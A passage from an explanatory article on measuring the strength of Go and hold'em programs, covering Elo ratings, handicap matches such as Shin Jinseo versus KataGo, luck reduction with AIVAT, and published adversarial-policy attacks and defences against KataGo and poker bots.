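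To test the idea, they wrote code that calculates exact exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. One was a version of Liar's Dice, and the others were variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They compared three standard policy-gradient methods with four more specialised ones, including a CFR-based method called ESCHER. They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, then reran the five best with new random seeds, for 7,000 training runs in all. The policy-gradient methods were generally the least exploitable and performed about equally. ESCHER was not competitive in any of the games.

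This is strong evidence that CFR is not necessary for training a network in such games, because the experiment was large and measured exploitability exactly. But Rudolph and colleagues are careful not to claim more. Four of the games are fairly similar, hold'em was not tested, and only one method represented each older family. All the methods were still improving when training stopped after 10 million steps.

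The study's results also do not cover two other uses of CFR. The first is solving a game that is small enough to store, which Cepheus depended on. Rudolph and colleagues themselves used a version of CFR this way to calculate near-equilibrium opponents for their comparison. The second is look-ahead during play, which DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL depended on. None of the methods tested in the study searches before acting.

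The theory has moved in the same direction, though the guarantee for policy gradients is still weaker. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method converges in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that some strategy produced during training, not necessarily the last, gets close to the target. The target is the equilibrium of a slightly altered game that rewards spread-out strategies, so it can differ from the equilibrium of the original game.

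*AlphaHoldem* (Zhao, 2022) describes a program that learned directly from self-play in three days on one PC. It beat Slumbot and DeepStack in a study of 100,000 hands and took about three milliseconds per decision. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy-gradient program that trained for 63 hours on four GPUs and, without search, beat Slumbot by 3.3 ± 1.9 bb/100 over a million hands. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes a network that also does without a fixed list of bet sizes. It starts with bets between a third of the pot and three times the pot, and learns which sizes to use.

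These programs show that beating a strong hold'em program doesn't require CFR or search. It is still unknown whether the best play requires them. GTO Wizard AI, which searches during play, beat Slumbot by about six times the margin of the 2026 policy-gradient program, but the two programs were also trained differently, and nobody has tested the same network against Slumbot with and without search.

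## Measuring strength against humans and programs

Nobody can calculate how far a full-size Go or hold'em program falls short of perfect play, so researchers mostly estimate its strength from matches. Husna and Müller could check KataGo against exact answers only because they used specially constructed endgames. A match result applies to the conditions of the match, most of which the tester chooses.

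The tester chooses the opponents, the number of games and the time limit for each side. A tight limit can make a superhuman program beatable. In a forum discussion of KataGo version 1.3, one user reported that Zen, an older program, beat KataGo 8–2 when KataGo was limited to one visit per move. A program may also keep calculating during the opponent's turn, which programmers call pondering. According to KataGo's set-up instructions, quoted in the forum thread *KataGo 22946962 playouts*, pondering makes it play faster and better, but testers who want a fixed limit should turn it off.

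Human opponents need a reason to try hard. Top professionals have played many casual games against Go programs, but the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that none of these games carried serious prize money until 2026. The tester must also decide whether the humans may study the program beforehand. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it for months. The professionals who played Libratus searched for its weaknesses during the match, and the program fixed some of them overnight.

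### Elo ratings

Programmers usually express strength in Go as an Elo rating, a number that predicts results from the difference between two players. If A's rating is D points higher than B's, A's expected share of the wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If A leads by 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so A should win 1/1.32 of the games, or 76%. Ratings change after each game, and more surprising results change them more. A would lose about three times as many points for a defeat as it would gain for a win.

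The same formula turns a match score into a rating difference. A forum user called inbae ran KataGo against Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. KataGo won 91 of 130 games, or 70%, which corresponds to a lead of 147 points. Over 130 games, luck can easily move the score by eight percentage points in either direction, so the true lead could be between about 85 and 220 points.

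The games started from a set of four-move openings, because both programs always played their top choice and might otherwise have repeated nearly the same game. Each program took Black 65 times. This balance mattered because White won 58% of the games.

Developers often track a program's progress during training with ratings from games between its own versions, but these ratings can mislead. If each new version beats the one before it 76% of the time, each step adds 200 Elo points. The tenth successor is then rated 2,000 points above the original, and the Elo formula predicts that the original would win one game in 100,000. This prediction holds only if every gain carries over to other opponents, and part of a gain may come from learning to exploit the previous version's habits.

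All the versions may also share an error. If none of them can judge a certain kind of position, none loses rating points for it, because no opponent exploits the mistake. KataGo's trouble with groups that form a closed loop was such an error. The zero point of a rating list is arbitrary too, so a program's self-play rating can't be compared with a human's rating on another list unless players from the two lists have played each other.

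Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. He bases this on how close its games are against itself and other top programs. It's an informed guess, but programs with the same blind spots would also play close games against each other.

### Measuring a wide gap with handicaps

Elo ratings become uninformative when one side wins every game. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol is consistent with a true winning chance of either 97% or 99.99%. A 97% chance would mean a gap of about 600 Elo points, while a 99.99% chance would mean about 1,600.

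In Go, handicaps can measure a gap in strength by the number of stones that makes the games even, and komi allows finer steps. When Morse practises against KataGo, he takes Black and 35 points of komi, which compensates for the difference in strength without extra stones on the board.

With a two-stone handicap, White usually receives half a point of komi instead of 7.5. Morse estimates that Black then starts about 18 points ahead, but he reports that FineArt, a program on the Fox Go server, still wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals. That win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 380 points even after the handicap.

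Evidence at larger handicaps is thin. The forum thread *Code Name* tallies fast games between professionals and a program. The human lost on time in the only three-stone game and won the only four-stone game. Humans won one of three games with five stones and both games with six. Seven games are too few to show which handicap would have been fair.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The winner's prize was 250 million won (about $170,000), including the playing fee, and a luxury car, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo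 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

| Game | Date | Result | Points Shin gave up from a lead of about 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | The whole lead |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | About 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | About 7 |

KataGo opened the first game with a strange approach move. Morse says Shin took this as a sign that the program would play to exploit him instead of looking for the best moves. Shin became too defensive, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre. The Korean reporter 이 (2026) wrote in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* that Shin resigned after 245 moves.

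In the second game, Shin used the flying dagger, one of the largest and most complicated joseki (standard corner sequences), which he had memorised along with KataGo's own answers. It filled a whole corner and left less of the board on which KataGo could catch up. KataGo's search does not account for what a person may have memorised, so it did not avoid the sequence. KataGo attacked later in the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing, but he won after almost five hours.

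Shin won the third game by taking territory and avoiding fights, a strategy that the Korean newspaper 서울신문 credited for the result in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). Morse pointed out that Shin deliberately gave up small amounts of his lead to keep the position simple. A player who is 18 points ahead can do this safely but one who starts level cannot, so a handicap game tests a somewhat different skill from an even game.

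信報 reported that Shin started the third game with a 99% chance of winning. If this was a typical program estimate, it was the chance of winning if KataGo played both sides. Against Shin, KataGo won one of three games at the same handicap. If its real chance had been 1% per game, it would have had only about a 3% chance of winning at least one of the three.

The match suggests that, under these conditions, two stones roughly cover the gap between KataGo and the best human player. Three games can't establish much more, since Shin's 2–1 win is compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from 9% to 99%. The result does make it unlikely that his chances were as poor as those of most professionals against FineArt. With a 10% chance in each game, he would have won two or more only about 3% of the time.

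Shin gave up about 7 points in the third game, which is close to fair komi. Taken literally, that would mean he could play KataGo almost evenly as Black with no komi. Morse mentioned this calculation but didn't believe the conclusion. In an even game, Shin would have no lead to give up to avoid fights, and he lost the fight he started in the first game.

The conditions also held KataGo back. With pondering, it could have used Shin's five hours as well as its own 20 seconds per move. An automatically generated news brief, DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, reported that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a lot of hardware for an amateur but far less than the organisers could have used. Morse said they had also turned down KataGo's handicap mode, which he thought might have won it the second game. But a strange move in the opening of the first game looked to him like handicap mode,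 and he considered it extremely unlikely otherwise. The settings for each game therefore remain unclear.

Shin said he had not beaten AI but was convinced that the gap had narrowed, according to the headline of 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*. One match cannot show a trend, since nobody has played an earlier one under the same conditions. The sponsors reportedly want to hold the match every year. Morse expects that next time they may keep the two stones but allow pondering and the full handicap mode. That would help show the combined effect of these two settings, but not the effect of each.

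### How luck hides skill in hold'em

A hold'em player can play well and still lose for a long time. To work out how many hands a test needs, a tester has to know the standard deviation, which measures how widely the result of a single hand varies. If that is σ, the average over n hands has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For a win rate of w per hand to stand out from zero at 95% confidence, 1.96 of these standard deviations must be no larger than w. This gives

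n = (1.96σ / w)²

Provost and colleagues report that GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. If 4.1 is one standard deviation, as in their other results, the standard deviation of a single hand's result, σ, was about 0.041 × √150,000, or 16 big blinds.

Strong professionals win around 5 bb/100, or 0.05 big blinds per hand. With a standard deviation of 16 big blinds per hand, detecting that edge takes (1.96 × 16 / 0.05)² hands, or about 393,000. With a standard deviation of 20, it takes 615,000. The four professionals who faced Libratus played a combined 6,000 hands a day, so they would need more than two months to play 393,000.

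Even then, the test would miss a real edge of 5 bb/100 half the time, because the measured win rate is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. A tester needs about twice as many hands to detect the edge four times out of five.

An edge three times as large takes a ninth as many hands to detect, and about 45,000 would have been enough for Libratus's margin of 14.7 bb/100. GTO Wizard AI's margin over Slumbot is nearly five standard deviations above zero, so luck does not plausibly explain the win. The size of the margin is less certain, with a 95% range of about 11 to 27 bb/100.

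### Duplicate deals and AIVAT

One way to reduce the luck of the deal is to play every hand twice with the cards swapped. Suppose program A gets aces against program B's kings and wins 60 big blinds. In the second hand, B has the aces, A has the kings, and the same shared cards come in the same order. If B wins only 50, A is 10 big blinds ahead over the two hands, even though both programs held the same cards.

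A person who played the same deal twice, once from each side, would remember the cards, whereas a program's memory can be cleared in between. Matches with humans therefore need two people and two copies of the program. The two people play each deal from opposite sides in separate rooms, each against one copy, and the tester adds up their results.

Duplicate deals don't remove all luck. If a program folds early in one game and goes all-in in the other, an unlucky river card costs it chips only in the all-in game. Mixed strategies add more luck, because a program may bluff with a hand the first time and give up with it the second time.

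AIVAT goes further by estimating the luck in each hand and subtracting it. It requires an estimate of each situation's value. When a card is dealt, the luck is the estimated value with that card minus the average estimated value over all the cards that could have been dealt, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, two players are all-in for 100 big blinds each with only the river card to come, and one has an 80% chance of winning. On average, that player wins 60 big blinds. If the player wins 100, the result is 40 above average, so AIVAT subtracts 40. If the player loses 100, the result is 160 below average, so AIVAT adds 160. The adjusted result is 60 whichever card comes.

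The method stays unbiased even when its estimates are wrong. Suppose it values the good card at +80 and the bad one at −70. Their weighted average is 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 70 = 50, so the method counts the good card as 30 of good luck and the bad one as 120 of bad luck.

| River card | Probability | Actual result | Estimated luck | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | +100 | +30 | +70 |
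| Bad | 20% | −100 | −120 | +20 |

The adjusted results still average 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60, the correct value. The average always stays correct because the method compares each estimate with the average of the same estimates, so the estimated luck averages zero. With poor estimates, the method just removes less of the variation.

AIVAT can treat a program's random choices in the same way if the tester knows their probabilities. If a program bluffs with a third of its weak hands, whether it bluffs this time is luck, just as the next card is. AIVAT can also average over all the private hands the program would have played the same way, instead of counting only the one it held. An outside player's probabilities are usually unknown, so AIVAT usually can't remove the luck in that player's choices.

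Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third. The number of hands a test needs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it falls to about a ninth. Detecting an edge of 5 bb/100 would take about 44,000 hands, or roughly a week at the pace of the Libratus match, instead of 393,000.

### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

The Annual Computer Poker Competition ended in 2018. Three years later, Slumbot's creator, Eric Jackson, put the program online for anyone to play, but matches against it lacked a strong method for reducing luck.

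The GTO Wizard Benchmark offers a stronger opponent and uses AIVAT to adjust the result of every match for luck. Researchers connect their own program over the internet, and the server deals the cards and tracks the pot and stacks. It reports the number of hands, the chips won or lost, and the luck-adjusted result, which also appears on a public leaderboard.

In their first study, Provost and colleagues had language models and four very simple players each play 5,000 hands. The simple players' scores served as a baseline for judging the language models' scores.

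| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| Always folds, or checks if it cannot fold | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.1 ± 26.2 |
| Chooses at random | −284.9 ± 30 |
| Always goes all-in | −380.6 ± 4.3 |

A program that loses more than about 65 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI would do better to fold every hand. Always folding loses less than the 75 bb/100 the program posts in blinds, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds its small blind first.

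The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, and they differ widely even though every match had the same length and the same correction. They imply a standard deviation after AIVAT of about 19 big blinds per hand for the player that always calls, which is more than in the match between GTO Wizard AI and Slumbot, but only 3 for the all-in player. This is probably because an all-in bet leaves only the reply and the cards to come, which are easy to value. A player who calls everything reaches many situations that a good player would avoid, where estimates based on good play are less accurate. The threefold reduction is therefore not guaranteed for every program.

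If the standard deviation per hand is reduced from 16 big blinds to a third of that, the win rate measured over 5,000 hands has a standard deviation of about 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). A match of that length can tell a weak player from a strong one, but two programs 5 bb/100 apart would need a much longer test.

### Comparisons that mislead

Many published win margins come from matches too short to measure them precisely. ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 16.5 bb/100 with a standard deviation of 6.9, so its true edge could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30. This result doesn't show that ReBeL is stronger than Libratus, which won by 14.7 bb/100, especially since Libratus played four people and ReBeL only one.

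Rankings can also depend on which opponents are included. Suppose program X loses to program Y by 1 bb/100 but beats a weak player by 60, while Y beats the same player by only 20. In a tournament between the three, X averages 29.5 bb/100 and Y averages 10.5. If the organiser removes the weak player, Y wins. Both rankings are correct, but the first measures who earns the most from this field, and the second measures who wins when X and Y play each other.

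Players may have no consistent order of strength. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games, all three get the same Elo rating, and the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing. For the same reason, results against a shared opponent are a poor substitute for a direct match. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 and ReBeL beat it by 4.5, but that does not mean GTO Wizard AI would beat ReBeL by 15. Some of the difference may come only from how well each program exploits Slumbot's fixed bet sizes.

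Giving two programs the same number of visits per move doesn't give them equal computing time if one runs faster. In inbae's test, KataGo had 36,000 visits per move and Leela Zero had 20,000, which took them roughly the same time. With a minute per move, KataGo managed about 350,000 visits and Leela Zero about 200,000, so equal visits would have favoured Leela Zero by giving it almost twice as much time. A tester who wants to know which network learned more from its training might still prefer equal visits, while someone choosing a program to play with would want equal time on the same machine.

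Strict limits on computing can also exclude a whole type of program. According to Provost and colleagues, the Annual Computer Poker Competition's limits no longer suited the field by the time the competition ended, because the strongest new programs did much of their calculation during the hand.

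## Testing for exploitable weaknesses

A Go program can beat every professional and still lose almost every game to an opponent that amateurs defeat. Ordinary matches rarely reveal this kind of weakness, because opponents who are trying to play well seldom reach the positions where the program makes mistakes.

Self-play also misses weaknesses that neither copy of the program can exploit, because they cause no losses. Some idealised forms of self-play approach an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but they calculate an exact best response at every step. A real program learns only from the games it plays.

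A tester can find these errors by training a second program to look for them. The second program learns an adversarial policy, which is a strategy for beating one particular program rather than for playing well in general.

### Training an attacker

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze one of KataGo's networks, so that it could not learn during the test, and trained an attacker on games against it. The attacker began with random play. It had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could get the network's output for any position, as can anyone with a copy of the program. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's as well would have taught it to play like KataGo.

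Ordinary tree search uses one network for both sides, which makes sense when a program plays itself. The attacker's search used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's for the replies. Suppose a trap works only if the opponent answers with one particular bad move. A search that assumes good replies would reject the trap. But if KataGo's network gives the bad move a probability of 80%, the trap works in about 80% of the simulations, and the attacker learns to set it.

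This method treats KataGo as if it played without search. Simulating KataGo's search as well is more accurate, but it multiplies the computation required by KataGo's number of visits, so the researchers mostly used the faster method.

An attacker that plays at random would lose every game to a strong KataGo network and learn little. Wang's team therefore started the attacker against an older, weaker network from KataGo's published training history. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a later network, and eventually gave KataGo more visits.

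An attacker that beats KataGo has exploited a weakness only if it is not a better Go player overall. The researchers therefore checked whether the two attackers they built needed much less computing than KataGo had and lost to players whom KataGo beats. Both attackers met these conditions, and both lost to human amateurs.

### The passing attack

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network of the time, which played without search. Without search, the network is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The attacker trained for 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computing used to train the network.

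The attacker secures one corner and scatters stones through the area that KataGo controls. A human would call those stones dead. KataGo's network then passes too early, the attacker also passes, and the game ends. Under the strict computer scoring used here, those stones count as alive, so KataGo gets no points for the empty areas around them and the attacker wins with its one corner.

Passing was a real mistake, because KataGo had trained under the scoring rule that made it lose, and its settings specified that rule. But Go players can fairly object that the mistake was shallow, since KataGo had won by any human standard. When KataGo searched with just 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the attacker also simulated KataGo's search. A simple patch stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves were inside territory that it would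 keep even if it passed on every later turn. The patched program was about as strong as before, and it won all 1,000 games against the attacker.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues answered the objection by training a new attacker against the patched program. This attacker could no longer win through an early pass, so it had to win on the board.

KataGo has another weakness, which an attacker can exploit by luring it into building a large ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo doesn't save the ring in time and loses all of it, which decides the game. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

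The attacker used 600 visits per move in all these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Ordinary | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Ordinary | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Ordinary | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker's win rates against longer searches are less precise. With only 50 games, its true win rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's total. That is over a hundred times as much as the passing attacker needed, so this weakness was much harder to find.

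Other Go programs share this weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its new opponents', and a player this weak should have won almost no games.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the attacker's game records and used it without help from a computer. On the online server KGS, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, whereas Shin Jinseo received two stones in his match with KataGo. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt. The weakness is therefore a general failure to handle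 one type of position, and is not limited to one sequence of moves or one network.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a cause in a comment on the essay *Go has been un-solved*. A convolutional network may count a group's liberties by passing information between neighbouring points. In a ring, information can travel all the way round, so a simple version of this method might count the same liberties more than once. The simple method would still give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated one that also works for rings. Wu was over 70% confident that the combination of convolution and too few examples of rings was the main reason.

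The team also compared the network's internal activity in two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed a ring or broke it. The activity was fairly similar through layer 25, then differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same parts. These results show where the network treats rings differently, but not what it computes there.

### Three attempts at a defence

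From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after the attacker trained for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 visits of search.

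*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether more thorough defences would hold up. The table gives its main results and a figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute that led the work.

| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
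| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

#### Training on known positions

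As players and researchers found more ring positions, Wu kept adding them until they made up a few tenths of a percent of the starting positions. The original attacker then stopped winning, but its win rate rose to 92% when Tseng and colleagues retuned it against the defended program. The retuning used 8% as much computing as the defence, and a slight variation on the attacker's old strategy was enough.

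A lack of ring positions in the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation. KataGo had trained on many of them by then, but what it learned from one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to others. Wu pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that rings, like capturing races in general, have a huge number of variations. The ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the group inside it can be alive, dead or unsettled.

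Besides its weakness with rings, KataGo was also vulnerable to the gift attack. Tseng's team trained the gift attacker from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. It sets up a position in which KataGo pointlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo needs to take one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life.

KataGo's inputs include the superko rule and mark the moves it forbids. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he switched to a different version of the rule. He thinks the network has overgeneralized from ordinary games, where the same shape occurs fairly often but is harmless because the moves were played in a different order.

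#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

By the end of the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games against the earlier attackers. The researchers then trained a new attacker, using less than 5% as much computing as the defender had. It won 81% of its games against the defender at 512 visits. It also used a ring, but a long, thin one with many stones that could be captured on the next move.

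This result shows that KataGo did not fail only because its training used hand-picked positions or a single attacker. It does not show that a new attack will always beat the latest defence. Each attacker in the nine rounds grew out of the previous one, so KataGo may have trained against too narrow a range of strategies. Producing the attackers also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo against them. The defence might therefore work with a method of finding varied attacks that needs less computing.

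The defence helped when KataGo searched longer. The new attacker's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not raise it. The final attacker from the nine rounds won more often, but it had used 26% as much computing as the defender.

#### Replacing the convolutional network

All the programs known to be vulnerable used, or probably used, convolutional networks, so convolution was an obvious possible cause. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points on the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

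The original attacker, which had never played against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause. Tseng's team thinks self-play is now the most likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face games that expose flaws in how it judges groups. But the team did not train a strong program without self-play, and a much deeper transformer might still learn to handle rings.

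*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines convolution with a transformer. This network also substantially reduced the cyclic attacker's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. But the attacker had not trained against the new network, and Tseng's results show that a good score against an old attacker can be weak evidence of robustness.

#### KataGo's newest networks

The most recent network in these attacks dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site has since released stronger ones, including a large network in April 2026, and its developers introduced transformers that summer. The site rates networks only by their games against one another, which would not reveal a weakness they all share. The earlier vision transformer lost to the cyclic attack, so the change of architecture alone is no reason to expect the new networks to be safe. It is still unknown how well they would do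 against an attacker trained to beat them.

Ke Jie, the former world number one who lost to AlphaGo, thinks people can now beat the best programs. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026), he said on a livestream in August that the trick is to pretend to be hopeless at Go, making messy moves that draw the program along until it collapses. He said a player can win this way even after giving the program nine stones. His account fits what Pelrine did in 2023, but it is not a controlled test of any 2026 network.

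### Measuring exploitability in hold'em

Poker researchers had been looking for the best response to their programs for years before anyone attacked KataGo. In limit hold'em, they can calculate it exactly. Once a program's strategy is fixed, the tester knows its range at every point in a hand and can work backwards from the end, choosing the most profitable action at each decision. Bowling and colleagues used this calculation to show how close Cepheus comes to perfect play.

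No-limit hold'em is too large for an exact best-response calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a shortcut called local best response. It requires the probability that the program would take each action with every hand it could hold. All hands start out equally likely. After each of the program's actions, the method multiplies each hand's probability by how often the program would take that action with that hand. This gives the program's exact range, meaning how likely it is to hold each hand.

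The method then compares its own possible actions, assuming that nobody will bet again. If there is nothing to call, the value of betting an amount a into a pot of P is

fP + (1 − f) × [w(P + a) − (1 − w)a]

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is the chance of beating the hands that call.

Suppose the pot is $100 on the river and the method holds a hand that beats 40% of the program's range. Checking is worth 0.4 × $100 = $40. If the program would fold 80% of its range to a $100 bet and call only with better hands, betting is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60, so the method bets.

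Lisý and Bowling tested two programs from the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, Slumbot and Act1, and two earlier University of Alberta programs called Hyperborean. The table shows their losses in bb/100. For the results in the last column, the method could choose among 56 bet sizes on the turn and river but only checked or called before then.

| Program | Loss when the method could only fold or call | Loss with 56 bet sizes |
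|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 105 | 506 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 72 | 468 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 52 | 376 |
| Act1 2016 | 41 | 330 |

Folding every hand loses 75 bb/100, less than a quarter of what any of these programs lost to the full method. In the competition, Slumbot had lost to the winner by only about 1.2 bb/100. The programs were closely matched because they had similar weaknesses that none of them could exploit. Act1 lost to Slumbot but was less exploitable in this test.

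Most of the losses came from grouping similar hands together. Both Hyperborean programs still lost more than 470 bb/100 when the method used only the bet sizes they had trained on, so misreading unfamiliar bets could not have been the main problem. But a program that distinguished every hand and had trained on only two bet sizes still lost 240 bb/100 once the method could use others.

### Why finding no weakness proves little

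Local best response plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more against a program than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If it wins nothing, the program may be strong, or the method may have missed a winning counter-strategy.

Local best response can underestimate how much a player can lose. Against a player who always calls, the best strategy is to wait until all the cards are out, then go all-in for 200 big blinds with any hand that is more likely to win than lose. Half of all hands qualify, and they win three quarters of the time, so the average gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead, even if later cards could still put it behind. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the turn, it won 49.

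Betting early also hurt the method's results against real programs. With all 56 bet sizes available from the first round, it won 76 bb/100 from Slumbot, a fifth of what it won when it waited to bet. Having more options would never make a true best response do worse.

In one case, where both sides were limited to two bet sizes, a full best response won 9 bb/100 from the program that distinguished every hand, so the researchers knew that the program could be beaten. Local best response lost 54 bb/100 to the same program. A tester who had only the second result might have concluded that the program was unbeatable.

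*DeepStack* (2017) reports a similar result. Local best response lost to DeepStack by more than 35 bb/100 under several settings. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the particular weaknesses that made earlier programs easy to beat. But the result does not measure how exploitable DeepStack was, and the program's designers acknowledged that a method with deeper look-ahead might find weaknesses.

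A learned best response can look further ahead. *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes how to train a new program against a frozen poker program and then estimate exploitability from matches between them, using AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. Because the opponent never changes, training is an ordinary single-player learning problem. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues combined this approach with tree search. Their method needs no special knowledge of poker, so it can also test Go programs. Wang's team reports that the method beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search, and in 65% when it had 800 visits.

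Even a trained attacker's win rate is only a lower bound on how exploitable a system is, because training can get stuck on a poor strategy. In Tseng's nine rounds, some versions of KataGo looked safer than the final one because the attackers trained against them had stopped improving, but the last attacker beat those versions too.

Training attackers also takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that needs less, because it searches directly for situations in which a program plays badly instead of training an opponent. The method can find errors quickly, but a tester would still have to check whether an opponent could create those situations in a real game.

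### How much the weaknesses matter

In the programs' defence, attackers get unlimited practice against a target that cannot adapt, an advantage no human opponent has in a match. Local best response also uses the probabilities behind every poker decision, while a human sees only the actions and some of the cards. A loss of 376 bb/100 in such a test therefore does not predict how much professionals would win from Slumbot. A program that kept learning, or changed its strategy between games as Libratus did, would also be harder to attack.

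But this defence is only about how easily someone could find the weakness, which still exists. Once a computer has found it, other players can learn it from game records, as Pelrine did. The defence is even weaker in poker, because an equilibrium strategy is supposed to be safe against an opponent who knows it completely.

Training on ring positions has made KataGo harder for people to beat. Pelrine repeated a newer attack by hand against the December 2023 network at one visit per move, but according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack requires more precision when KataGo uses more visits, which makes it difficult for humans to learn.

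Rings almost never occur in normal play, which explains how KataGo could be widely used from 2019 without anyone apparently exploiting them. The weakness may hardly matter to someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. But the rarity of rings doesn't protect KataGo from an opponent who wants one on the board, because that opponent can usually get it. KataGo's strength therefore depends partly on which positions its opponents choose to play.

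More search helps, and any test should include several search settings. But KataGo still lost most of its games to the original cyclic attacker at 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Relying on search also leaves the network's misjudgment of the position in place and depends on looking ahead to correct it. This works better against the gift attack, where the damage is only two or three moves away, than against cyclic attacks.

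## Testing language models at Go and hold'em

KataGo and GTO Wizard AI play only the kinds of game their developers built them for. A general language model has learned about Go and hold'em mostly from what people have written about them, and it plays from a written description of the position. Its score therefore also depends on how well it reads the description and follows instructions.

### How a model receives the position

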